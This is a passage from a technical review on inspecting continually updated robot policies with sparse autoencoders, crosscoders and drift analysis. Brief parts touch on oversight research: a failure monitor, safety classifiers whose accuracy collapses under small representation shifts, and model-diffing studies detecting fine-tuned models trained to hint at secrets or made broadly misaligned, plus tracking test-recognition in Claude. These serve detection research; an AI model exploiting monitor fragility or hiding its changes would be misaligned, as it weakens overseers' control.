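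The method scores each feature by how well its activity around an event matches a brief pulse, a step up or a step down. The actual window is five steps on either side of the event, but in a simplified example with one step on either side, the step-up template is $(-0.82,\; 0.41,\; 0.41)$. A feature with activations 0, 1, 1 scores 0.82, while one that stays at 1 throughout scores 0. The method finds features whose activity changes at an event, rather than features that are just highly active. It misses events that leave the gripper's path unchanged, such as an object slipping.

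Jin and colleagues then set the top features to zero one at a time. On OpenVLA, this lowered success by an average of 19.2 points for event-based features, 4.5 for the features that were most active overall, and zero for random ones. The method was much less selective on Pi0.5. Removing a single feature from the backbone had little effect, while removing almost any highly ranked feature from the action expert brought success close to zero, regardless of how the features were ranked. This shows that the action expert is sensitive to these features, but it is little evidence of what any one of them represents.

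Gentler changes were more informative. Amplifying either of two action-expert features by half made the simulated arm lift a bowl 6 to 7 cm higher, and the arm still completed every trial. One of the two features came from the random sample, so the ranking missed a feature with a clear effect. Scaling features changed how closely a real arm approached chips of the requested colour, but not reliably enough to control which colour it moved towards. The neuron-based steering of Häon and colleagues had no consistent effect on the same robot.

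### Checking an old dictionary on a new policy

An update can make a dictionary outdated in three ways. The dictionary may reconstruct the new activations poorly, a feature's name may no longer be accurate, or a feature may no longer drive the robot's actions. The tests in these papers can detect each problem, but each needs its own test because a dictionary can pass one and fail another.

To check the reconstruction, the inspector runs stored frames through the new policy and measures $U = 1 - R^2$, the share of variance across whole activation vectors that the old dictionary leaves unexplained. She should compare $U$ with its value before the update, not with zero, because MIND's monitor worked even though its dictionary for OpenVLA left 19.5% unexplained on the LIBERO-Spatial frames used for fitting and 22.3% on new starting arrangements. A rise of two or three points is therefore normal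 for new scenes, but a jump to 50% would be a clear warning. On the real robot, most of each activation's length came from an offset common to all activations, which Ahmed and colleagues subtracted before fitting. If an update moves that offset, recalculating it may reverse much of the rise in $U$.

A low $U$ isn't enough if the inspector wants to intervene through the dictionary. Jin and colleagues replaced OpenVLA's activations at one layer with a dictionary's reconstructions while the robot worked. At layer 31, the reconstruction explained 99.5% of the variance, but success fell from 68.0% to 34.8%. At layer 16, it explained 99.9% and the robot never succeeded. Pi0.5 still succeeded more than 95% of the time at every layer they tried. Repeating this test after an update would show whether the old dictionary still preserves what the policy needs to act.

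The names need a separate check, because a feature can still help rebuild the activations after its meaning has changed. Suppose the robot learns to pause above the bowl before grasping, and the feature named "gripper closing next" now also fires during the pause. If it fires on 150 frames before a closure and on 100 during pauses, its precision is 0.6 and the name no longer fits. The inspector can detect this by repeating MIND's precision and recall test with the same limits. She needs new recordings as well as stored ones, because the old policy never paused there. For names that describe the next action, she also has to relabel the stored frames, because the new policy may choose a different action for the same image.

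Only the action expert learns in the 16-robot fleet, so a feature in a backbone dictionary could keep its name but lose its effect, as could a backbone probe. Only repeating an intervention, by clamping the feature or setting it to zero, would reveal this. The result has to match the old one in direction as well as size, because Pi0.5 moved in the opposite direction to the one its features' names implied from the start. These tests are safer in simulation. Strong edits can make a real arm move violently, so Jin and colleagues limited their edits on hardware.

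None of the three teams reports running these checks across an update. Ahmed and colleagues tested new scenes and a new task, but only with the policy they had fitted the dictionary on. Jin and colleagues also worked with fixed policies. Swann and colleagues came closest by comparing a series of fine-tuning checkpoints, but they compared averages over all features and did not report whether any particular feature kept its meaning or effect.

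The checks matter even more when the features guide the update. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) fits an autoencoder on a policy's visual tokens, freezes it, identifies features associated with failures, and uses them to correct the policy. As with probes used in training, such a feature could stop activating while the fault remains, so an operator should also check success rates and the features of a newly fitted autoencoder.

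How often an operator could run the checks depends on the update schedule. The operator could measure $U$ at every release, since this needs only stored frames. Fitting a new dictionary took Jin and colleagues a few GPU-hours per layer, which is longer than the 96-robot fleet goes between updates. An operator who freezes the backbone could avoid some of this work by monitoring only backbone features. MIND did so on simulated Pi0.5 and reached an AUROC of 0.976 with 1% false alarms. The operator would still need to test the alarm on the new policy's failures, because its weights come from the old policy's failures.

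## Comparing a model before and after an update

A dictionary fitted before an update has no feature for a pattern that the update introduces. A crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on two or more models at once, can learn features from both versions. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), a self-described preliminary research note from the AI company Anthropic, introduced the method for language models. The crosscoder sorts features into those both versions share, those the update removed and those it added. Such a list would be useful to someone inspecting a learning robot, but the original training method often puts features in the wrong group.

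### One code, two decoders

For an input $x$, let $h^{\text{old}}(x)$ and $h^{\text{new}}(x)$ be the activations of the two versions at the same layer. The encoder reads both and computes a single number per feature:

$$f_j(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_j^{\text{old}}\cdot h^{\text{old}}(x) + e_j^{\text{new}}\cdot h^{\text{new}}(x) + b_j\big)$$

Most of these numbers are zero for any one input. Each version then has its own decoder, which rebuilds that version's activations from the shared numbers:

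$$\hat h^{\text{old}} = b^{\text{old}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{old}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{new}} = b^{\text{new}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{new}}$$

If a feature matters to only one version, the other version's decoder has no use for it, and its direction should shrink to zero length. The relative norm compares the two lengths:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{new}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{old}}\rVert}{\max\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{new}}\rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{old}}\rVert\big)}\right)$$

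The score is 0.5 when a feature's old and new directions have equal length, 1 when it has no old direction, and 0 when it has no new direction. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) count features scoring from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared, those scoring 0.1 or below as old only, and those scoring 0.9 or above as new only. The score depends only on length, so a feature whose direction has turned by 90 degrees but kept its length still counts as shared. An inspector would have to compare the directions separately.

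### How a shared feature comes to look new

In the original design, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h^{\text{old}} - \hat h^{\text{old}}\rVert + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h^{\text{new}} - \hat h^{\text{new}}\rVert + \mu\sum_j f_j(x)\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{old}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{new}}\rVert\big)$$

The last term keeps the code sparse, and $\mu$ sets its weight. It adds the lengths of a feature's two decoder directions, so dropping the shorter direction lowers the sum by that direction's full length. If the lengths are 1 and 4, the sum falls from 5 to 4. An ordinary sparse autoencoder fitted on both activation vectors joined end to end would penalize the length of the joined direction, $\sqrt{17} \approx 4.12$, so dropping the shorter part would lower the penalty by only 0.12. The crosscoder's penalty therefore pushes features towards belonging to one version, even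 when both versions share them.

For example, suppose both versions encode "gripper touching the bowl" along the same direction, with strength 1 in the old version and 4 in the new one. The other features leave an error of length 3 in each version, at right angles to this direction. With $f = 1$ and $\mu = 0.2$, each version's part of the loss is:

| Version | Decoder leaves the feature out | Decoder includes it in full |
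|---|---|---|
| Old | $\tfrac12\sqrt{3^2+1^2} = 1.58$ | $\tfrac12 \times 3 + 0.2 \times 1 = 1.70$ |
| New | $\tfrac12\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 2.50$ | $\tfrac12 \times 3 + 0.2 \times 4 = 2.30$ |

Training lowers its loss by dropping the feature from the old decoder and keeping it in the new one. The relative norm becomes 1, which makes it look as if the update created the feature. The feature's true strengths in the two models would have given 0.875, which is below the cutoff for "new only". Minder and colleagues call this error complete shrinkage.

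They describe a second fault, latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder stores one shared concept twice. A shared feature with two directions of length 1 adds $2\mu$ to the penalty when it is active with $f = 1$. An old-only feature and a new-only feature of length 1 together add the same amount, so the penalty does not favor the shared feature. In a crosscoder for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, they found pairs of old-only and new-only features with identical directions.

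To detect both faults, they ask how well a supposedly new feature explains the old version's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{old}} = \arg\min_{\beta}\sum_i \big\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{new}} - h^{\text{old}}(x_i)\big\rVert^2, \qquad \nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{old}}}{\beta_j^{\text{new}}}$$

where $\beta_j^{\text{new}}$ is the same quantity for the new activations. A ratio near 0 means that the feature really is new, and a ratio near 1 means that both versions have it equally. In the bowl example, the ratio would be 1/4 if nothing else in the activations correlated with the feature. Computing the ratio on the reconstruction errors alone reveals shrinkage, because the missing feature is left over in the old version's error. Computing it on the reconstructions reveals decoupling.

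The crosscoder trained with the original loss marked 3,176 features in Gemma's middle layer as new, but most failed these checks. The correction replaces the length penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of inputs. The loss then no longer penalizes a direction's length directly, and storing a concept twice takes two places instead of one. Most of the features that this corrected crosscoder marked as new passed the checks.

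A causal test supported the same conclusion. The researchers added the new features' contributions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how far the resulting next-word probabilities still were from the real chat model's. The half of the BatchTopK features with the highest relative norms closed 50% of the gap over the first few words of an answer, while the lower half closed 6%. With the original loss, the relative norm was uninformative, since the top half did no better than the bottom half.

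Even the corrected crosscoder left out much of the difference between the models. Over whole answers, using all its features closed 59% of the gap, and the part it failed to reconstruct contained at least as much information about the chat model's behavior. The crosscoder also can't distinguish a feature that the update created from an old feature that is now active on different inputs. For a robot, this means it can't show whether the robot has learned to recognize a cup or has started using an existing cup feature in a new situation.

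### Reserving features for one model

BatchTopK has its own bias, towards shared features. It selects a feature that lowers the error by 0.6 in each version ahead of one that lowers it by 1.0 in only one version. Features that belong to one model also tend to be hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that these features are active on more inputs than others and more often mix several meanings.

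Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, counter the bias by dividing the dictionary in advance. Some features belong only to model A, some only to model B, and the rest are shared. Apart from a small term that revives inactive features, the loss of this dedicated-feature crosscoder is

$$\mathcal{L} = \big\lVert h^{A} - \hat h^{A}_{A\cup S}\big\rVert^2 + \big\lVert h^{B} - \hat h^{B}_{B\cup S}\big\rVert^2$$

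where the subscripts show which features may contribute to each reconstruction. A feature reserved for A gets no training signal from B's errors, so nothing pushes it to become shared.

They tested the design on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two models. It recovered more of those 102 than a standard crosscoder or a design with designated shared features, but usually produced more false positives. They then compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, an unrelated language model, reserving 5% of the features for individual models. The reserved features included one in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Adding either feature's direction to its own model's activations shifted the answers accordingly, while adding it to the other model's activations had little effect.

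The standard crosscoder found only a broad version of the Chinese feature, and none of its features belonged fully to one model. On a scale from 0 (Qwen only) to 1 (Llama only), its 500 most Llama-like features averaged 0.89 and its 500 most Qwen-like features averaged 0.17. The dedicated design explained the same share of the variance in activations, 81.7%.

The researchers also compared GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model and found a feature that makes GPT-OSS refuse requests for copyrighted text, a difference they hadn't known to look for. But most reserved features didn't correspond to a meaningful difference in behavior, and the results varied between training runs. Across five runs with different random starts or different shares of reserved features, the broad Chinese feature appeared every time, the American exceptionalism feature four times, and narrower pro-China features two or three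 times.

This design suits an operator who replaces one policy with another that has a different architecture. It looks less suitable for routine updates, because in preliminary experiments it could perform poorly when one model was a fine-tuned version of the other.

### Finding small changes

Most robot updates resemble fine-tuning, where the change may be small but still alter behavior. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, built a crosscoder for this case. It designates 20% of the features as shared and leaves the other 80% to account for differences, with a smaller limit on how many of those can be active at once. An extra loss trains them to predict the change itself:

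$$\mathcal{L}_{\Delta} = \big\lVert (h^{\text{new}} - h^{\text{old}}) - (W^{\text{new}} - W^{\text{old}})\,z_{\Delta}\big\rVert^2$$

Here $z_\Delta$ contains the activations of the non-shared features, and the matrices $W$ contain their decoder directions. Shared features can't contribute to this prediction, so they can't account for the difference.

The choice of training text also amplifies the change. Kassem and colleagues had the old model answer half of 200,000 general prompts and the new model answer the other half. They then ran every prompt with its answer through both models, so the activations cover situations that each version tends to produce, and every comparison uses identical text.

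They tested the method on ten fine-tuned language models with between 1 and 9 billion parameters, each with a known change:

- two had learned false facts, one of them about baking cakes
- one had learned to give hints about a secret word without revealing it
- one had picked up a preference for cats from training on number sequences
- six had become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice

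For each model, the researchers took the three non-shared features with the highest relative norms and tested whether changing them affected the model's behavior. Delta-Crosscoder found a feature that did in all ten cases. The design with designated shared features succeeded in six cases, and a BatchTopK crosscoder with 400 active features succeeded in four. For the version with 200 active features, the paper counts four successes but lists five. The paper calls the failures "false positives", but they are false negatives, because the method missed a change that was there.

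The most useful check for an inspector is a null test. Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, using a version of the relative norm where 0.5 again means equal lengths. All non-shared features scored between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method produced no false differences. This test is easy because identical copies give identical activations. A harder test would compare two models fine-tuned on the same harmless data in a different order, so that the weights differ but nothing important has changed.

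Features that score as new may also reflect something the old model could already do. When the researchers added the cake feature to the original model, it endorsed a false baking temperature that it otherwise rejected. A similar result on a robot would mean that the update had made an existing movement easier to trigger. However, *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* warns that common interventions such as adding a direction may push a network into states it never reaches by itself, so a successful intervention may produce behavior that the old network would never show unaided.

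### A hundred robot releases

All these experiments used language models, and each crosscoder compared two models at a time. Following a fleet would mean comparing a long series of versions. Language-model researchers have taken some steps in this direction. Jiralerspong and Bricken note that Anthropic compared internal representations over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to track when behaviors linked to recognising a test emerged. A crosscoder could also have one decoder per checkpoint, so that the inspector could plot a feature's length over time:

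$$\hat h^{(k)} = b^{(k)} + \sum_j f_j\,d_j^{(k)}, \qquad k = 0, 1, \dots, K$$

As with CKA, the inspector would need matched recordings, with the same frames and the same starting noise for every version. Jiralerspong and Bricken used 100 million pairs of activation vectors. If each frame gives 500 vectors, that many pairs would take 200,000 frames, or about five and a half hours of video at ten frames per second. A fleet would record this quickly, though the inspector should spread the sample over many more hours of work to avoid near-duplicate frames.

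Following Kassem and colleagues, who used answers from both models, the inspector could record some runs with the old policy and some with the new one, then feed all the frames to both. This would also avoid the mismatch between recordings that weakened Ruiz and colleagues' drift measurements. As the fleet reaches new situations, the inspector has to add new frames and run the old policy on them too. The operator therefore has to keep the old weights in runnable form, not just saved activations, along with the settings that scale the robot's inputs and outputs.

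The inspector should keep one version of the model as a fixed reference. If she only compares neighbouring releases using newly fitted dictionaries, she has to match the features again at every step. In MIND, two dictionaries for the same unchanged policy shared about 82% of their named features. If each new fit lost 18% at random, only $0.82^{10} \approx 14\%$ of the features could be followed through ten fits. The real loss would probably be smaller, because some features reappear more reliably than others. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues) avoids fitting a new dictionary from scratch by fitting one before the model is fine-tuned and then fine-tuning the dictionary too. Each feature then has a known predecessor, although its meaning can still change.

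The inspector needs to fit the crosscoder several times even for a single comparison. If a feature appears in two of every three fits, as the American one did with 5% of the dictionary reserved, a single fit will miss it a third of the time, but three independent fits will all miss it only once in 27 times. As with an ordinary dictionary, the inspector also needs a baseline, which comes from fitting a crosscoder to two copies of the same version.

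Slow change is the hardest to catch with pairwise comparisons. Suppose each release shortens the direction of the feature "person's hand near the gripper" by 2%. On the scale used in the null test, the score for neighbouring releases is

$$\frac{0.98}{1 + 0.98} = 0.495$$

which is within the range that identical models produced. After 100 releases, the length is $0.98^{100} \approx 13\%$ of the original, and a comparison with the first version gives $0.13/1.13 \approx 0.12$. On its full schedule, the 96-robot fleet would reach 100 releases in about five working days. No pair of neighbours would have raised an alarm.

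Comparing every release with a fixed reference would catch a loss that builds up gradually, and so would adding up the small changes between releases. The total loss from a steady trend grows in proportion to the number of releases, while the total from independent measurement errors grows only with the square root of that number, so the trend stands out ten times more clearly after 100 releases than after one. A fixed reference is less useful on its own when a policy has been intentionally taught many new tasks, because the policy will differ from it in many harmless ways. The inspector will then also need a newer reference to see what the latest update changed.

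No single amount of drift is safe for every monitor, so an operator would have to measure how much her own tolerates. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues artificially disturbed the representations that safety classifiers for language models read, by what they estimated was about one degree. AUROC fell from 85% to 50%, while the classifiers' average confidence fell by only 14%. By contrast, Shire and Kim's real updates barely changed AUROC.

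### A changed world or a changed model

A robot's average activations can change because an update altered the network or because the camera now shows something different. *Decomposing Representation Drift via Interventions* (2026) separates these causes by treating the network that computes the representation as one variable in a causal model of the whole system. The model is then used to work out how the representation would change if only the surroundings changed, and how it would change if only the network did.

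An example with a single feature illustrates both the idea and its main difficulty. Suppose the feature has the value $wx$, where $w$ is a weight in the network and $x$ is the number of objects in view. An update raises $w$ from 1 to 1.5, while the average of $x$ rises from 2 to 3. The table gives the feature's average for each combination of $w$ and average $x$.

| | Old frames ($x$ averages 2) | New frames ($x$ averages 3) |
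|---|---|---|
| Old network ($w = 1$) | 2 | 3 |
| New network ($w = 1.5$) | 3 | 4.5 |

The average rises by 2.5 in total. If the world changes first, the world accounts for 1 (from 2 to 3) and the model for 1.5 (from 3 to 4.5). If the model changes first, the model accounts for 1 and the world for 1.5. The reason is that the two changes multiply:

$$2.5 = \underbrace{w\,\Delta x}_{1} + \underbrace{x\,\Delta w}_{1} + \underbrace{\Delta w\,\Delta x}_{0.5}$$

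The last 0.5 exists only because both changed, and in each order it is credited to whichever change came second. The same work's other version, *Causal Analysis of Representation Drift for Robust Deployment*, adds an attribution that doesn't depend on the order. It is modelled on the Shapley value from game theory, which averages a contribution over all possible orders, and here it assigns 1.25 to each cause. This is a fair convention for dividing the credit, but the 0.5 still has no single cause. An inspector who wants to know what reversing the update would do needs the table instead, where going back to the old network on the new frames lowers the average from 4.5 to 3.

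An operator who keeps old frames and old weights can fill in all four cells directly. The decomposition is meant to work without such pairs by estimating both terms with variational inference, a statistical method. This would help a fleet operator who had deleted the old recordings or had never run both versions on the same frames.

Without paired recordings, the decomposition needs a stronger assumption, called relative identifiability. A representation is identifiable if the available information determines it up to a limited set of changes, such as a rotation. If a feature's average flips from 2 to −2, the scene may have changed, or the update may have reversed the feature's sign while the scene stayed the same. The averages alone fit both explanations. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) describes exact agreement between training runs as generally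 unrealistic and instead proves agreement within an error tolerance for certain kinds of model. The decomposition's experiments support its assumption, but it is not yet known whether the assumption holds for a VLA that has had hundreds of updates. Matched recordings are safer when the operator can collect them.

### Which change in the world matters

Even when the operator knows that the surroundings have changed, she may not know which part of the change matters. A warehouse might get new lamps, new boxes and a new shelf in the same week, and only the boxes might cause errors. Panda, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Model Drift Detection*, look for the inputs whose usefulness to a fixed model has changed. Their measure is

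$$R^{S}(h) - R^{S\cup\{k\}}(h)$$

where $R^S(h)$ is the average error of model $h$ when it receives only the inputs in the set $S$ and the rest are zero. The difference is the amount by which the error falls when the model also receives input $k$.

Suppose knowing a box's width used to lower the average error from 0.50 to 0.20, but with the new boxes the error falls only from 0.50 to 0.45. The benefit has dropped by 0.25, from 0.30 to 0.05. The TRIPODD method takes the largest such difference over many sets $S$ and compares it with a threshold. To set the threshold, it repeatedly shuffles old and new examples together and records how large the difference gets by chance. If the new lamps don't affect the error, they don't trigger an alarm.

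Panda and colleagues tested TRIPODD on ten synthetic and five real datasets. It performed better than earlier interpretable methods and about as well as detectors that give no explanation. To use it on a robot, an operator would need the correct answer for each example and inputs that a person can name. Single pixels have no useful meaning, so the inputs would have to be measured quantities such as box width or camera height. The operator would also have to run the same version of the policy on both sets of data, because otherwise a policy update could look like a change in the world.

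TRIPODD finds inputs whose relation to the error has changed, but it doesn't establish what caused the change. Box width, for example, might have changed together with weight. *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift* (2025) extends these explanations towards causes, so that people such as factory operators can see where to intervene.

### When the robot changes what it sees

A robot's frames depend on its actions as well as on the world, but the four-cell table accounts only for the world. Suppose the updated policy holds the camera further back, so that more objects are in view even in an unchanged room. Of the rise in $x$ from 2 to 3, 0.6 comes from the new camera position and 0.4 from extra objects in the room. The table below shows the feature's average when each policy controls the robot.

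| | Old surroundings | New surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy in control | $1 \times 2 = 2$ | $1 \times 2.4 = 2.4$ |
| New policy in control | $1.5 \times 2.6 = 3.9$ | $1.5 \times 3 = 4.5$ |

Averaged over both orders, the update now accounts for 2.0 of the total rise and the world for 0.5. In the split based on recorded frames, each accounted for 1.25. That split correctly describes how the network responds to given frames, but it includes the effect of the robot's own habit in the world's share. An operator who relied on it might search the room for the cause of a rise that came mostly from the robot.

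Filling in this second table requires time on the robots. The operator can get the 2.4 by leaving the old policy on a few robots after a release. The change from 2.4 to 4.5 measures the update's whole effect in the present surroundings, including its effect on what the camera sees. She usually can't run the new policy in last month's warehouse, so the 3.9 would have to come from a simulator or a rebuilt scene.

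The comparison is fair only if the robots with the old policy and those with the new one have similar jobs, so she should assign the old policy at random or rotate it between stations. Robots in the same room can also affect one another. If those with the new policy leave the shelves untidy, those with the old policy will see untidy shelves too, and part of the update's effect will look like a change in the world.

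In a fleet that keeps learning, changes in the world also change the weights. When a shop moves its freezer, the robots record the new layout, training uses those recordings, and the next release has different weights as a result. An inspector comparing the two policies would attribute the resulting behavior to the update, even though the freezer's move prompted it. To trace the behavior back to the move, the inspector has to know which recordings went into the release.

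## Designs that limit what may change

The tools described so far are meant to track changes to a policy's weights during training. An operator can instead limit what may change, either by freezing all the trained weights and storing new experience in a separate memory, or by fixing the concepts a model must use while the network that recognizes them keeps learning. Both designs make inspection easier, but the robot's behavior can still change.

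### A frozen policy with a growing store of skills

Singh, Pancholi and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI*, describe a robot system with a growing memory. Most of the authors work at Skylark Labs, the company that develops CFAM for dangerous jobs such as bomb disposal, so the results are the developer's own. On top of a frozen base policy, CFAM has three parts that also stay frozen after the lab:

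- The sensor module turns camera images and other readings into 3D positions and a binary code for the situation.
- The reasoning module, a vision-language model, splits an instruction into skills such as reaching, grasping and carrying.
- The action module retrieves a stored example of each skill and fits it to the scene.

Everything the robot learns in the field goes into records called competence capsules. A capsule holds the code of the situation it applies to, a recorded movement, the 3D positions of some points on the object, and corrections to the base policy's perception and action. It also holds two numbers, which set how strongly to apply the corrections and how long to keep the capsule.

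To use a skill, the system counts how many binary digits differ between the current code and each stored one, and selects the capsules within a set distance. It then looks for the simplest transformation $T$ that carries the stored points $\mathcal{A}$ onto their current positions $\mathcal{A}'$:

$$T^{*} = \arg\min_T\; D_w(T\mathcal{A}, \mathcal{A}') + \lambda\,\Omega(T)$$

Here $D_w$ is a weighted distance and $\Omega$ penalises complicated transformations. Suppose two points on a bowl were at (0, 0) and (10, 0) cm in the demonstration and are now at (20, 5) and (20, 15). The bowl has turned 90 degrees and shifted, so a recorded gripper position of (5, 8) becomes (12, 10). The robot applies the same transformation to the whole movement and checks for collisions before it starts.

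CFAM normally writes a new capsule when the base policy's confidence is low, the situation is near the edge of an existing capsule's range, and the sensors confirm that the skill succeeded. The new capsule contains the adjusted movement, so later adjustments can start from it. The system deletes capsules that go unused for long enough and merges those that are very close together.

An inspector of such a robot can keep relying on what she learned about each frozen part. She can also list the capsules, compare the list with last week's, and delete a capsule without retraining. The fields that Singh and colleagues list include neither a capsule's date nor a link to the capsule it came from, so the operator would have to log both.

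### What Skylark Labs measured

Average success per skill rose from 74.0% to 87.9% after the robots worked through a series of varied conditions and stored new capsules. Success on whole tasks rose much less. The table compares the system's success rates, in percent, with those of Pi0, which the team trained on the same data and then updated with LoRA.

| Robot | CFAM, before → after | Pi0, before → after LoRA |
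|---|---|---|
| Arm | 68.6 → 70.8 | 59.2 → 52.6 |
| Four-legged robot | 59.7 → 61.9 | 52.3 → 46.7 |
| Humanoid | 60.8 → 63.2 | 55.0 → 49.2 |
| Drone | 71.5 → 73.9 | 58.5 → 53.1 |
| Off-road vehicle | 68.5 → 70.3 | 55.6 → 50.8 |

These gains are hard to reconcile with the headline. Each task has two to four skills. If a task needed two skills that succeeded independently, the per-skill figures would imply that task success rose from 55% to 77%. Singh and colleagues caution that the two measures use different units and can't be multiplied in this way, but an operator mostly cares about whole tasks. The drone's gain is about two of its 90 trials, and the paper has no confidence intervals.

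The paper is also inconsistent about the test. According to the table captions, the team scored the enlarged store on the held-out test tasks, but the limitations section reports that nobody retested the physical robots on those tasks after the store grew.

In a test of forgetting across five simulated environments in sequence, CFAM lost an average of 0.5 percentage points on earlier environments, compared with 11.4 for Pi0 with LoRA. But the paper doesn't mention replay for the LoRA policy, and replay prevented most forgetting in the experiments described earlier. The result therefore favours CFAM over fine-tuning apparently done without replay, but doesn't show how CFAM would compare with fine-tuning that uses it.

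### Zeva's memory of its own attempts

*Zeva* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the policy frozen, but its memory usually lasts only one episode, which here can include several attempts at the same task. After each action chunk, an encoder turns the action and the resulting change in the scene into two vectors, one for the stage of the task and one for the action's effect. Before the next chunk, Zeva retrieves the effects stored for the most similar stages and feeds them to the policy as extra context.

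In 100 simulated episodes, cumulative success rose from 26% to 73%. This rise alone is weak evidence of learning, because the measure counts an episode as solved once any attempt succeeds and so can't fall. A policy with a fixed 26% chance of success on each of four independent attempts would reach $1 - 0.74^4 = 70\%$ without learning anything. The comparison is rough because episodes vary in difficulty and the four plotted points are selected milestones, not consecutive attempts.

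Removing the memory gives better evidence. On five real chemistry-lab tasks, with 20 episodes each, average success was 78% for the full system, 65% without the memory that carries over between attempts, and 42% without either that memory or the short record of the current attempt.

A person can plot the movement in a CFAM capsule, but Zeva stores learned vectors and averages similar ones together, which makes its records harder to interpret. These vectors also enter the policy's attention layers, so the same camera frame can produce different activations when the memory differs, even though no weight has changed. Anyone reusing an old probe on Zeva therefore has to match the memory as well as the frames.

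### What a list of stored items leaves out

When several capsules apply at once, CFAM blends them. The combined correction to the base policy's action is

$$\Delta a = \frac{\sum_i w_i q_i\,\Delta a_i}{\max\left(1, \sum_i w_i q_i\right)}$$

where $\Delta a_i$ is a capsule's own correction, $w_i$ shrinks with its distance from the current situation, and $q_i$ is its confidence. Suppose one capsule has a combined weight $w_i q_i$ of 0.9 and moves the gripper 2 cm to the right, while another has 0.6 and moves it 3 cm to the left. The sum is $0.9 \times 2 - 0.6 \times 3 = 0$, so the gripper doesn't move sideways at all. If the inspector deletes the first capsule because it looks harmless, the gripper moves 1.8 cm to the left.

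Capsules interacted in tests on LIBERO. Capsules that correct errors raised the success rate by 6.9 points when used alone, and capsules that extend a skill's range raised it by 5.3. Together, the two kinds raised it by 16.1 points, more than the 12.2-point sum of their separate gains.

Deleting a faulty capsule may also come too late, because the system may already have used it as the starting point for others or merged it with its neighbours. If the capsule went unused after an accident, it may have expired before anyone looked. An operator would need regular snapshots of the store and a log of which capsules each movement used. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the robot can reuse a wrong capsule, but they haven't measured how often the system writes one.

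A store can also become less useful as it grows. *RoboMME-Interference* (Rathi, 2026) tested versions of Pi0.5 with added memory. Each version received a demonstration it needed for a simulated task, followed by recordings of unrelated sessions. The best version succeeded in 45.3% of episodes with the demonstration alone, 38.4% after one unrelated session and 19.3% after seven. It succeeded in 18.2% with no history. The demonstration was in the store throughout, so an inspector checking the store's contents would have found nothing missing.

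With seven unrelated sessions, adding a step that selects the session most like the robot's current view brought success back to 44.7%. Rathi notes that this search was easy because the current view resembled the demonstration. In *Memory Retrieval in Visuomotor Policies for Long-Horizon Robot Control* (2026), policies that relied only on a vision-language model's judgment of relevance succeeded 18% of the time, compared with 41% for policies that also learned retrieval by predicting actions.

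Even when a robot retrieves a stored record, the fact in that record may not explain the record's effect on behaviour. *Beyond Success Rate* (Luo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) altered stored records in a simulated colour-memory task and compared 388 pairs of runs. Changing stored numbers by the smallest step the computer can represent flipped 11.9% of outcomes between success and failure, although the process of installing the change may have contributed. Exact repeats flipped no outcomes. Swapping in a record with a different fact had no clear effect beyond that of swapping in one with the same fact.

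The policy performed close to chance on the colour task, so the result doesn't show that robots generally ignore what they store. In another test, where the robot had to recall which drawer held an object, memory raised success from 39.1% to 74.3%. But the colour task does show why a change in behaviour after deleting a record isn't enough to establish that the robot uses the record's content. An inspector should also replace the record with another that has the same content, and check that behaviour changes less than it did after the deletion.

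### Concepts fixed by a decision tree

In the second kind of design, the weights keep changing but the concepts used to explain the model stay fixed. Cho, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on medical records, not robots, in *Tree of Concepts*. They fit a small decision tree to an initial group of patients and then froze it. The tree sorts patients into at most 16 groups using up to four yes-or-no questions in a row, such as whether a measurement is above a threshold. Each group is a concept with a readable rule.

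A network $f$ learns to estimate the probability that a patient $x$ belongs to each group, and a second part, $g$, predicts the medical outcome from those probabilities alone. Both keep learning as new patients arrive, with replay of old ones, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), z(x)\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{CE}\big(g(f(x)), y\big)$$

Here $z(x)$ is the group the tree assigns, $y$ is the true outcome, and CE is cross-entropy, which is small when the right answer gets a high probability. The frozen tree labels every new patient, so nobody has to annotate concepts by hand.

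The next table compares the method with XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees. Both use replay. The first score in each cell is for earlier patient groups and the second is for the newest. Scores are AUROC, except for diabetes, where they are macro-F1 (a balance of precision and recall, averaged over the classes).

| Data | What changes | XGBoost | Tree of Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
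| Heart disease | Age group | 0.78 / 0.85 | 0.80 / 0.85 |
| Diabetes | Age group | 0.55 / 0.61 | 0.59 / 0.63 |
| Deaths in intensive care | Admission year | 0.76 / 0.81 | 0.78 / 0.82 |
| Deaths in intensive care | Age group | 0.74 / 0.78 | 0.76 / 0.80 |

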